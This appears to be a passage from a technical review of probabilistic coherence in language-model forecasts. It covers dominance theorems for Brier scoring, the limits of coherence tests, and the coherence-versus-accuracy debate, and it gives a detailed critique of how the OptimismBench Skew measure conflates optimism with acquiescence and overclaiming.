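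*A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce, 1998) presents de Finetti's result as a game. A miser receives a dollar for stating a number for each of several claims, and later pays back a penalty equal to her Brier score. If she states 0.6 for a claim and 0.2 for its negation, she pays back 10 cents if the claim is true and 50 cents if it is false. With 0.7 and 0.3 she would pay 9 cents or 49 cents, so her first choice costs her an extra penny whether or not the claim is true. According to *Proper scoring rules, dominated forecasts, and coherence*, de Finetti's argument about bets leads to the same concept of coherence.

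Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved a general version for any finite list of events. It has two parts:

- If a forecast is incoherent, some coherent forecast has a strictly lower total penalty in every possible outcome.
- If a forecast is coherent, no other forecast does at least as well in every possible outcome.

The penalty can be any continuous proper scoring rule, not just squared error. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has a 60% chance expects a squared error of 0.24 if they say 60%, and 0.2425 if they say 65%. Absolute error is not proper, because the same person could lower their expected error from 0.48 to 0.47 by saying 65% instead of 60%.

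In one of Predd and colleagues' examples, one event can happen only if another does. We can think of the first as a team winning a tournament and the second as the team reaching the final. One forecaster gives the team a 95% chance of winning but a 55% chance of reaching the final, which is incoherent. Another gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 90% chance of reaching the final, which is coherent.

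| What happens | Penalty for 95% and 55% | Penalty for 60% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| The team wins | 0.205 | 0.17 |
| It loses in the final | 1.105 | 0.37 |
| It misses the final | 1.205 | 1.17 |

Geometry shows why an incoherent forecast always has a larger squared error than some coherent one, whatever the outcome. The two answers for a complement pair give a point, with the first answer on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical. The two possible outcomes are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts are the points on the straight line between them. An incoherent forecast lies off this line. By Pythagoras' theorem, the foot of the perpendicular from the forecast to the line is closer to both corners than the forecast is, and the squared distance to a corner is the total squared error if that outcome occurs. With more events, the coherent forecasts fill a many-sided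 solid, and the point in it nearest to an incoherent forecast is again closer to every possible outcome.

Moving a complement pair to the nearest coherent pair reduces total squared error by g²/2, the first term in the formula. This removes the gap but leaves the tilt, so the second term, 2t², is unchanged. A gap of ten points guarantees an improvement of only 0.0025 in the Brier score, compared with the 0.25 scored by answering 50% to everything.

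The theorem guarantees only that some coherent forecast scores better than the incoherent one, not that every coherent forecast does. For answers of 0.6 and 0.6, only coherent pairs that put the event between about 49.01% and 50.99% score better whether or not the event happens. A forecaster who says 55% and 45% is coherent, but if the event doesn't happen, their total is 0.605, which is worse than the incoherent forecaster's 0.52.

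The guarantee also applies to the group of answers as a whole, not to each one. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, lists among the theorem's conditions that the scoring rule be additive, so a gain on one event can offset a loss on another. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%, and a model answers 0.7 that it will happen and 0.5 that it won't. The nearest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4. Correcting the answers lowers the total squared error from 0.34 to 0.32 if the event happens, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it doesn't. But the first answer was exactly right and is now ten percentage points too low, so its expected squared error rises from 0.21 to 0.22, while that of the second falls from 0.25 to 0.22. Someone who only wanted the chance of the event would have been better off with the original answer. The same limit applies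 to ArbitrageForecaster, the tool Paleka and colleagues built to correct models' answers.

### What passing a test proves

Andrews bases his case for coherence tests on the "if and only if" in de Finetti's theorem. The theorem is an example of what he calls a representation theorem, a proof that someone's behaviour satisfies certain rules if and only if some objective would account for it. For stated probabilities, the objective is a probability distribution. So if they pass a full coherence test, no further check can show that they are incoherent, which a collection of separate checks can't guarantee.

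Answers are coherent if and only if they fit some probability distribution, and that distribution can be biased. So no coherence test on those answers can detect a coherent bias.

Andrews finds the same pattern in choices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a shopper's purchases at different prices obey a certain consistency rule if and only if they maximise some utility function. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test on GPT-3.5, giving it budgets to divide up in four areas of decision-making. On an index with a top score of 1, it averaged above 0.997 in all four areas, better than human subjects in comparable experiments. Its choices were therefore close to fitting some set of tastes, but those tastes need not be good ones. A third theorem, by Echenique and Saito, covers beliefs and preferences together, and Andrews warns that a model could pass that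 test as well even if both were "terrible".

Andrews and Sarkar's fourteen events, built from four ranges for a stock's daily return, let us put numbers on this. Suppose three hypothetical forecasters know nothing about the stock. One gives every event a 50% chance, another is certain of a large rise, and the third gives each range a 25% chance and works out the other probabilities from that.

| Forecaster | Incoherence (linear program) | Brier score if there is a large rise | Brier score otherwise |
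|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to everything | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Certain of a large rise | 0 | 0 | 0.571 |
| 25% for each range | 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |

The first forecaster would have looked perfectly coherent if tested only on complement pairs and paraphrases. So would a model that pulled all its answers halfway to 50%, turning 90% and 10% into 70% and 30%. The larger set of questions shows that the first forecaster is incoherent, because four ranges at 50% each add up to 200%. The dominance theorem guarantees that some coherent forecaster beats the first one whatever the stock does, and the third forecaster does so here. But no set of questions would reveal incoherence in the second forecaster, who has the worst Brier score of the three unless the stock has a large rise.

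Andrews concludes that coherence tests should complement tests of calibration and accuracy but can't replace them, since each kind can find faults the other misses. Philosophers who defend coherence don't claim it is enough either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes probabilism, the view that degrees of belief should obey the probability rules, as "relatively weak and undemanding". It mentions further principles, including the Principal Principle, which requires people to match their beliefs to the chances they know. That principle would rule out assigning a 90% probability to heads on a coin known to be fair.

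### Is coherence worth having?

The traditional argument for coherence is that incoherent people are open to a sure loss. Joyce thinks this is the wrong kind of reason, because losing money is a practical misfortune with no obvious bearing on whether someone's beliefs fit the facts. The philosopher Brian Skyrms defended the argument by saying that the loss only dramatizes the underlying fault, which is that the person values the same prospect differently depending on how someone describes it. Joyce accepts this reading but replies that the fault then lies in the person's preferences, and it remains unclear what is wrong with the beliefs. Joyce's objection has some force for language models, which usually aren't betting. Andrews and Sarkar say that nobody can trade on the forecasts they collected, so their "profits" only measure incoherence.

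Joyce's argument against incoherence is based on accuracy instead of money. He compares a degree of belief to an estimate, which should be as close as possible to the true value. It can make sense to estimate that a baseball player will get 3.27 hits in his next ten at-bats, even though he can't get exactly that many. If rational people want their beliefs to be close to the truth, and for any incoherent set of beliefs some coherent set is closer to the truth in every possible world, then incoherent beliefs fail to meet a standard that doesn't depend on betting.

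This argument depends on how we measure closeness. Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, objects that two of the six axioms Joyce relies on for this are implausible and that the argument fails without them. Pruss thinks the accuracy arguments provide some evidence for probabilism, "but not very much". He develops a complaint from John Norton that insisting on strictly proper scoring rules favours coherence from the start. For example, squared error makes the answers 0.6 and 0.6 worse than 0.5 and 0.5 in every case, but absolute error gives both pairs a score of exactly 1.0 whatever happens, so coherence no longer has a guaranteed advantage. This is a serious difficulty for someone trying to establish what rationality requires. It matters much less to someone who has already decided to grade forecasts by Brier score, because the theorem follows mathematically from that choice.

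Psychologists also argued over whether coherence is a good way to judge people. Kenneth Hammond distinguished coherence standards, which test whether judgements obey logic or probability theory, from correspondence standards, which test whether judgements match what happens in the world. According to Dunwoody, Hammond argued that researchers' verdicts on human competence depend on which kind they choose. Tversky and Kahneman mostly tested coherence and found systematic errors, while Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues mostly tested correspondence and came to a more favourable view of people's competence.

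The best-known case is base rates, the overall frequencies of events. In word problems, people tend to ignore base rates, though Bayes' rule requires using them. Dunwoody and two colleagues had people predict events from base rates and a cue, over 200 trials with feedback and then 100 without feedback. People who had experienced stable base rates chose the answer that matched the base rate 56% of the time, compared with 37% for people whose base rates had varied. In a later experiment, people relied on base rates 69% of the time when doing so had paid 10% more, even though the base rates were unstable, and 26% of the time when it had paid 10% less. Word problems alone wouldn't have shown that people used base rates when it helped them predict. Hammond wanted researchers to use both standards, and FABBS's profile *Kenneth Hammond, PhD* describes him as favouring a middle approach, especially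 in public policy.

*How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) criticizes coherence as a standard for beliefs, using the example of someone who thinks there is a 99% chance that HIV does not cause AIDS and a 1% chance that it does. These probabilities are coherent. Thabo Mbeki's South African government held a similar belief, and researchers estimate that the resulting delay in treatment caused some 330,000 deaths. Someone who gave a 99.9% chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 1% chance that it doesn't would be incoherent, but would have got people treated.

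Arkes and colleagues also searched for evidence that incoherence leaves people worse off. They found 107 articles on money pumps, in which a trader repeatedly exploits someone's circular preferences, but none showed this happening to a real person. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals, where people choose one lottery but put a higher price on another, only four tested whether the reversals left people worse off. In one of those four, reversals fell from 33% of choices to fewer than 5% after nine rounds of trades that exploited participants' inconsistencies. Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers for relevant studies and received ten suggestions, of which one was worth a closer look.

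They admit that the lack of evidence that incoherence does harm doesn't show that it is harmless. Many researchers may have taken the harm for granted and never looked for it. Most of the research they reviewed is also about choices, such as which lottery to play, and provides little evidence about whether contradictory probabilities are inaccurate. The point about learning doesn't easily apply to language models. People who keep losing money change their behavior, but a model with fixed weights and no memory between conversations will keep making the same mistake.

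Arkes and colleagues' argument that full coherence is out of reach is also weaker for language models. They imagine someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances, who would have to compare 4,498,500 pairs of beliefs. They say this would take over six years of working days at one second per pair, but it actually comes to about 156 eight-hour days. A computer could compare that many pairs of numbers very quickly, although testing every combination of beliefs is still intractable.

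They object to treating coherence as a universal test of rationality, but they don't dismiss it altogether. For example, courts should treat like cases alike, and presenting evidence inconsistently can prevent this. In one study, 45% of legal professionals found a defendant guilty when the DNA evidence came as conditional probabilities, compared with 32% when the same evidence came as counts of people.

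Arkes and colleagues knew of only one study that compared the coherence of people's beliefs with their accuracy on a decision that mattered. In that study, as they describe it, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, for the base rate of prostate cancer, the accuracy of the PSA test used to screen men for it, and the chance of having cancer given a test result. The researchers checked whether each person's answers were consistent with one another under Bayes' rule, then compared the answers with the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

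This is one study of one medical question, so it can't settle how coherence and accuracy relate elsewhere. Its result is consistent with the dominance theorem, which compares an incoherent forecaster with a corrected version of the same forecaster. An economist's incoherent probabilities could have been much closer to the medical evidence than a colleague's coherent ones, even though the economist could have improved their total score by adjusting them.

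## Can paired questions show whether a model is optimistic or pessimistic?

Cho and Koshiyama built OptimismBench, a set of paired questions about success and failure, to detect optimism from contradictions alone. They call a model optimistic if its two answers add up to more than 100%, and pessimistic if they add up to less. By this measure, fourteen of the sixteen models they tested were optimistic. The scores are stable enough to reflect a real property of the models, but the sum only shows whether the two answers are too high or too low overall, not which outcome the model favours.

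### How OptimismBench works

The main test uses sixty vignettes, ten each on everyday life, academic work, projects, business, public policy and health habits. In the exam vignette, a university student has attended most classes and reviewed the material, but some topics still feel unfamiliar. The model answers each question separately, giving a whole number from 0 to 100 and a sentence or two of reasoning. Cho and Koshiyama left out base rates and wrote the vignettes so that reasonable estimates could range from 20% to 80%.

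They call their measure Skew:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

The part in brackets is the chance of success that the failure answer implies. If a model gives a 65% chance of passing and a 45% chance of not passing, the second answer implies a 55% chance of passing, so Skew is +10. A model's overall Skew is the average over all vignettes. Cho and Koshiyama leave out answers of exactly 50, which they treat as refusals to commit, but including them changes the scores by at most 1.3 points.

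Skew is easy to misread because it combines two answers. On the health vignettes, GPT-5.4-mini scored +19.9 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −10.2. The sums of their paired answers therefore differ by 30 points, an average of 15 points per answer. The paper mistakenly says that the two models' answers about whether someone will keep exercising differ by 30 points.

Fifteen control items state the probability or let the model calculate it. One gives the acceptance rate of a graduate programme as 25%, and another asks about rolling more than 4 on a fair die. Every model gave the right values, so the average offset was 0. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the distortion appears only when a model has to construct a probability itself. The control rules out trouble with the scale or simple arithmetic, but it doesn't show what a positive Skew means on the other vignettes, because a model that tends to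 agree with questions could still copy 25% from the text.

On the main test, GLM-4.7-flash had the highest Skew, at +16.6. Llama 3.3-70B and GPT-5.4-mini both scored +13.1, GPT-5.4 scored +10.0, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1. Gemini Pro 3.1 had the lowest positive score, at +4.2. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) scored below zero. All sixteen scores differed significantly from zero.

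Skew also seems to be a steady property of each model. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, moved the scores by less than a point. Longer or shorter instructions didn't change the sign of the scores. When seventeen models answered in six languages, scores varied more between models in the same language (a standard deviation of 7.2 points) than between languages for the same model (1.5 points). Sonnet, for instance, ranged from −7.7 in English to −9.1 in Spanish.

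Cho and Koshiyama reviewed the wording of any pair whose sum was off from 100% by more than 20 points on average across the models. This helps catch questions that aren't true opposites, but it may also have lowered the scores, because it selected the vignettes with the largest contradictions for possible rewriting.

### What post-training changes

A base model has only learned to continue text, and post-training turns it into a chat model that follows instructions. Cho and Koshiyama compared the base and chat versions of eleven models.

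| Model | Skew, base | Skew, chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
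| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

After post-training, skew fell in all five Qwen models and rose in all four Llama models. Post-training therefore seems to shift skew in different directions for different developers. But the sign changed in only six of the eleven pairs, and two of those six started or ended within half a point of zero, so the claim in the paper's abstract that post-training "sets the sign of the bias" seems too strong.

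The evidence for a consistent direction within each family is also limited. If each model were equally likely to move up or down, five models would all move the same way one time in sixteen, and four models one time in eight. Cho and Koshiyama give probabilities half as large, which is correct only if the direction was chosen in advance. In addition, only about 60% of answers from the two larger Llama base models were usable, and only 11% from Mistral's.

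The most extreme scores may have nothing to do with optimism or pessimism. The base version of Llama-3.2-1B scored −33.7, but a model that answered 33 to every question would score −34. Gemma-2-2b scored +36.0, the same as a model that always answered 68. Both models are very small, so it wouldn't be surprising if their answers depended little on the question.

### Swapping success and failure

The formula for Skew simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100. Exchanging the two answers therefore leaves the score unchanged.

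| P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Reading in OptimismBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 0 | Neither |
| 95 | 5 | 0 | Neither |
| 60 | 60 | +20 | Optimistic |
| 70 | 15 | −15 | Pessimistic |
| 15 | 70 | −15 | Pessimistic |

The 70/15 pair comes from Cho and Koshiyama's abstract, where a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. The formula classifies this model as pessimistic, though many people would call it optimistic because it seems to neglect the risk of failure. Both descriptions are defensible, since 70% looks too pessimistic next to the 85% chance of success implied by the failure answer, and 15% looks too optimistic next to the 30% chance of failure implied by the success answer. In a similar case in the paper's appendix, GPT-5.4 gave the exam student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. Cho and Koshiyama call this response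 pessimistic because its Skew is −8.

Optimism bias normally means overestimating good outcomes and underestimating bad ones. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) use this definition in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, where they compare a model's estimate for itself with its estimate for an abstract person. They count a higher estimate for itself as optimism if the situation is good, and a lower one as optimism if it is bad. Skew treats both kinds of outcome alike, so overestimating good outcomes raises the sum and underestimating bad ones lowers it. Equal errors cancel, as the previous section showed, so a model that is equally optimistic about good and bad outcomes has a skew of zero.

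This affects some of the robustness checks too. In one, Cho and Koshiyama added a sentence of good or bad news to each vignette. GPT-5.4's estimates differed by 20.5 points between good and bad news, and Sonnet's by 25.8, but GPT-5.4's Skew stayed positive and Sonnet's stayed negative. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the direction of the bias is robust. But Skew can stay the same even when a model becomes much more hopeful, for example if good news raises its estimate for passing by ten points and lowers its estimate for not passing by ten.

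In another check, GPT-5.4 was told that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and was asked to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. Cho and Koshiyama compare this fall with the model's Skew of +10.0 and say that the warning removed about a third of the bias. But if the model had followed the advice exactly, lowering its success answers by five points and raising its failure answers by five, its Skew would have stayed the same and the correction would have appeared to fail. The comparison also mixes two scales, the average answer and the sum of the paired answers. If the mean covers both questions equally, a fall of 3.5 points in the average takes seven points off the sum, which is well over a third of the bias.

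In a small pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama applied the same formula to other kinds of ratings. When they asked how strongly the model would recommend acting and how strongly it would recommend not acting, six of the seven scores were negative, with Llama 3.3-70B at −69.6. When they asked how significant the opportunities and risks were, all seven scores were positive, from +16.2 to +42.3. They conclude that models don't have a single optimistic or pessimistic tilt that carries over between tasks. That may be true, but these scores are even harder to interpret than the main ones because the two ratings in each pair don't have to add up to 100. Someone can be lukewarm about both acting and not acting, and a project can have both large opportunities and large risks.

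### Other reasons for a high sum

The scores could also reflect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. A model that agreed too readily would rate both "passes" and "does not pass" too likely and have a positive Skew, while a model that disagreed too readily would have a negative Skew. If so, fourteen of the models agree slightly too easily and two Claude models don't agree easily enough. This explanation fits the scores as well as optimism and pessimism do.

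*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that models leaned towards "no" when asked yes-or-no questions in English. Braun tested five models on 7,595 questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. He first offered two options, such as "valid" or "void" for a contract clause, and then asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this clause valid?" In English, this change raised the number of answers against the first option by between 31% and 203%. Four of the five models still leaned towards "no" when he asked whether they disagreed that the clause was valid, although "no" now meant that it was valid. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish. Cho and Koshiyama, who call this work AcquiescenceBench, describe it differently, as measuring a "yes-bias" in four models.

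Braun's results show that the form of a question can shift answers in one direction regardless of content, and that the direction isn't always "yes". They can't directly explain the OptimismBench scores, because he tested older models and asked for one-word answers instead of probabilities. The stability of Skew across languages is slight evidence against an explanation based on question form, since Braun's pattern was clear only in English.

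Cho and Koshiyama tried to rule out a related problem, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), by rewriting the vignettes to be about "you" or a close friend. The scores of the two models they tested changed by less than two points. This is reasonable evidence against sycophancy, but it doesn't address acquiescence, because every version still proposes success in one question and failure in the other.

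The other rival explanation is that people, and perhaps models, give extra weight to the outcome that a question names. It grew out of support theory, which Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed to explain why different descriptions of the same event lead people to different probabilities. In this theory, people weigh the evidence, or "support", for the outcome in the question against the support for its alternative:

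P(A rather than B) = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

If success has a support of 6 and failure has 4, the answers are 60% and 40%. The formula's answers for two outcomes always total 100%. Tversky and Koehler reported that people's judgements of two opposite outcomes also add up to 100%, and that contradictions appear when there are more than two outcomes. So the original theory doesn't predict a positive Skew.

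In *The Relation Between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% for two outcomes. They revised the formula to allow such totals by letting people treat the named outcome differently from the other one. Suppose that naming an outcome multiplies its support by 1.5. The chance of success becomes 9 / (9 + 4), or 69%, and the chance of failure becomes 6 / (6 + 6), or 50%, so skew is +19. It would still be +19 if the support for success and failure were swapped, so this effect is unrelated to hope.

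A total of 100% doesn't prove balanced judgement either. According to *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty* (2000), asking for a number makes people divide a 100-point scale between two outcomes, which draws their attention to the one the question left out. The numbers may then add up even if people's underlying feelings of certainty don't.

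### High sums without good or bad outcomes

If a positive sum meant optimism, it should disappear when neither outcome is good or bad. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, provide the most useful evidence, though they weren't studying optimism. They gave models 160 items to classify, each with three possible labels. In 100 items, the label described whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the other 60, it described whether the evidence on a medical research question was affirmative, negative or inconclusive. The models gave a probability that each label applied and, separately, a probability that it didn't.

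The two probabilities added up to 105.4% on average, both for Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and for Qwen3.8-27B when it wrote its probabilities out. The excess of 5.4 points is close to the Skew of +5.1 that earned Gemini Flash 3 the label "optimistic". But these models were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and it is hard to see what they would be hopeful about in that task. Because the models and tasks differ, the result doesn't prove that the OptimismBench scores have the same cause, but it does show that a sum this far above 100% doesn't require optimism.

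Li and colleagues could also work out which answers were too high. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so the probabilities for single labels must average 33.3%, and those for "not this label" must average 66.7%. Jev and Qwen had the same average sum, but Jev was too high mainly on the single labels, where it averaged 38.0%, and was less than a point too high on the negated ones. Qwen was about right on the single labels but 4.6 points too high on the negated ones.

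Qwen's result suggests a further problem for OptimismBench. In the examples that Cho and Koshiyama give, the failure question is the success question with "not" added, as in "passes" and "does not pass". If a model overestimates the probability of statements containing "not", it will look pessimistic. Including some vignettes where the good outcome contains the "not", as in "relapses" and "does not relapse", would separate this effect from pessimism.

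Other researchers have measured the same sums without mentioning optimism. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) had nineteen models assign numbers to words for probability, then added the numbers for each pair of opposites and subtracted 100, as Skew does. It treats the result only as a failure of the two numbers to add up to 100.

Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, had GPT-4o write 517 uncertain claims, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ, and the negation of each. They counted how often a model's two probabilities added up to a total more than 5, 10 or 15 points away from 100%, without separating totals that were too high from those that were too low. When they asked directly for a probability and averaged five replies, GPT-4o's totals were off by more than 5 points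 on 82% of pairs and by more than 15 on 46%. Totals from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 were off by more than 15 points on about 90%.

Cho and Koshiyama present the sign as their improvement on this work. But averaging signed gaps also loses information. If half of a model's totals were 120% and the other half 80%, its Skew would be zero, while Freedman and Toni's method would count every pair as a failure. It makes sense to report both measures.

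### Measuring each answer from 50

Cho and Koshiyama recognise that a positive Skew can arise in different ways. They split it into two parts by comparing the average success answer and the average failure answer with 50, the middle of the scale:

Skew = (average P(success) − 50) + (average P(failure) − 50)

If the first part is positive and the second negative, the paper calls this classical optimism, and it calls the reverse pessimism. If both are positive, the model is overclaiming, meaning it rates everything too likely. If both are negative, it is underclaiming. The paper reports the two parts for six models, from a pilot with five runs. The last column of the table, which isn't in the paper, averages the success answer with the chance of success implied by the failure answer.

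| Model | P(success) − 50 | P(failure) − 50 | Skew | Type by their rule | Combined chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +7.3 | +5.8 | +13.1 | Overclaiming | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.2 | +5.5 | +9.7 | Overclaiming | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.2 | +6.4 | +6.1 | Pessimism | 46.7% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | +3.8 | +1.2 | +5.0 | Overclaiming | 51.3% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | −1.9 | +5.6 | +3.8 | Pessimism | 46.3% |
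| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −6.6 | −1.1 | −7.7 | Underclaiming | 47.3% |

None of the six models shows classical optimism, although five have a positive Skew. Haiku and Pro 3.1 count as pessimistic, though Haiku only barely. Cho and Koshiyama concede that GPT-5.4-mini's score comes from inflating both answers and not from "directional optimism", but their main table still lists the model as optimistic.

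The split would separate optimism from overclaiming if 50% were the right average answer, but nothing in the vignettes establishes that. The exam student has attended most classes and reviewed the material, so a chance of passing well above 50% seems reasonable. Cho and Koshiyama describe Sonnet's failure answers as "near-accurate" because they average 48.9%, but this is accurate only if about half of these invented people and projects would fail. The types change completely under different assumptions about the true average.

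| True average chance of success | GPT-5.4-mini's errors on success and failure | Type | Sonnet's errors on success and failure | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +17.3 and −4.2 | Classical optimism | +3.4 and −11.1 | Classical optimism |
| 50% | +7.3 and +5.8 | Overclaiming | −6.6 and −1.1 | Underclaiming |
| 60% | −2.7 and +15.8 | Pessimism | −16.6 and +8.9 | Pessimism |

Each model's errors add up to its Skew in every row, so the scores can't tell us which row is right.

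The two parts are still useful for comparing models. All the models answered questions about the same vignettes, so the unknown true average affects them equally and cancels out. By the combined chance of success, Flash 3 is the most hopeful of the six and Pro 3.1 the least. Sonnet, supposedly the only pessimist, is slightly more hopeful than Haiku and Pro 3.1. The models span about five points on this measure but almost 21 on Skew, so they differ much more in how high their answers tend to be than in how hopeful they are.

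Differences of about a point here may well be noise. Elsewhere the paper gives GPT-5.4-mini's two parts as +6.7 and +6.4, which would lower its combined chance from 50.8% to 50.2%. Skew and the combined chance of success have a correlation of about 0.5, but six models are far too few to distinguish this correlation from zero. Cho and Koshiyama have released all the responses, so anyone could repeat the calculation for all sixteen models.

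The researchers claim less for the benchmark than its name suggests. They rightly caution that Skew measures internal consistency, that its size is meaningful only in comparison with other models, and that they have not yet collected human answers to the same questions. But the comparison they recommend also relies on sums, so it ranks models by how high their answers are.

### What would validate Skew?

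A better test could detect optimism even when the outcomes are unknown, by using situations where the number of winners or losers is fixed. Suppose exactly one of four applicants will win a scholarship. To be coherent, a model's estimates of each applicant's chance of winning must average 25%. The same is true of its estimates of each employee's chance of being laid off if a company will lay off exactly one of four. An optimistic model's estimates would average above 25% for the scholarship and below 25% for the layoff. If a model merely agrees too readily, its estimates would average above 25% for both.

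The same answers could measure both optimism and the tendency to agree. If a model averaged 34% for the scholarship and 28% for the layoff, its answers would be nine and three points too high. Half the sum of these errors, six points, would measure the tendency to agree, and half the difference, three points, would measure optimism. This assumes that the tendency to agree is equally strong in both vignettes, which testers could check with outcomes that are neither good nor bad, such as Li and colleagues' labels. If Skew measures optimism, models with a high Skew should also give the scholarship a much higher probability than the layoff.

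Many situations in OptimismBench have no fixed total of successes, since every student can pass an exam. To validate Skew there, researchers would need real cases with known results, such as unpublished exam records that no model could have seen in training. They could describe each student in a vignette, ask a model for the chances of passing and of not passing, and compare its average answers with the actual pass and fail rates. The model's optimism would be half the difference between its error on passing and its error on not passing. Researchers could then check whether models with higher Skew are also more optimistic by this measure. With 400 students, the pass rate would have a margin of error of up to five percentage points, so measuring any one model's optimism to within two points would take a few thousand students.

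## Does incoherence come from what the model believes or from how it is asked?

Much of the incoherence comes from how the model is asked. GPT-OSS-120B contradicted itself when it answered fourteen related questions in separate conversations, but the contradictions almost disappeared when it answered them all in one reply. An irrelevant remark in the prompt could make its answers about ten times more incoherent. Making a list of numbers add up is partly arithmetic, so these results don't settle what the model believes. Researchers who look for beliefs in models' decisions or internal activity find that stated probabilities are a fair but imperfect guide to those beliefs.

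Psychologists distinguish competence (an underlying ability) from performance (observed behavior). Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to language models in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* and warn that an irrational answer may reflect the phrasing of a question or the method of evaluation. In one example they cite, GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. Models also state probabilities as numbers, so a bias toward common numbers could distort those probabilities even if the model's underlying estimates were coherent.

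### Noise that pulls answers towards 50%

An early explanation of incoherence was that models have coherent estimates but report them noisily. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Llama 2, all long superseded. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as rainy and cold, and half about politics and society, such as Britain and Greece leaving the EU. The models gave only a number for each event and for combinations such as "A and B" and "B and not A".

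Zhu and Griffiths combined the answers into eight sums that should all equal zero. One is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), and another is P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B). In people's answers, sums that add as many terms as they subtract average near zero. Sums with one extra added term average above zero, and sums with two extra average about twice as high. All four models showed the same pattern. Larger models deviated less than smaller ones from the same developer, but none was fully coherent.

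Two theories of human judgement can explain this pattern, and both assume that the underlying probabilities are coherent. In the "probability theory plus noise" model, which Costello and Watts proposed in 2014, people estimate a probability by sampling cases and counting those in which the event happens. They misread each case with probability d. Suppose an event happens in 10 of 100 cases and d is 0.1. On average, one of the 10 yeses becomes a no and nine of the 90 noes become yeses, so the count is 18. The misreadings are random, but they don't cancel out, because there are more noes to misread. If p is the underlying probability, the average answer s is:

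s = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

This pulls every answer towards 50%, and averaging many repetitions doesn't remove the pull.

The other theory, the Bayesian sampler, gives the same formula without assuming that any cases are misread. A few cases are weak evidence, so it makes sense to combine them with a prior expectation. If someone finds x yeses in N sampled cases, and their prior counts as β extra yeses and β extra noes, their estimate is (x + β) / (N + 2β). On average this equals (1 − 2d)p + d, where d = β / (N + 2β). With eight cases and β = 1, d is 0.1, so an event that happens in none of the eight cases still gets a probability of 10%.

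Here is what the formula does to one coherent set of probabilities when d is 0.1.

| Event | Underlying probability | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Not A | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| A and not B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B and not A | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| A or B | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The answers for A and for not A still add up to 1. The answers for A and for B add up to 0.92, and so do those for "A and B" and "A or B", as they should. But the answers for A and for "B and not A" add up to 0.84, 0.1 more than the answer for "A or B". If we divide "A or B" into three parts ("A and not B", "B and not A", and "A and B"), the answers add up to 0.94, which is 0.2 too much.

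Different checks therefore detect different distortions. In Paleka and colleagues' list, the Negation and AndOr checks would miss a pull towards 50%, but the But check would catch it. Such a pull also can't make complement pairs add up to more than 100% on average, so it can't explain the positive scores most models got on OptimismBench.

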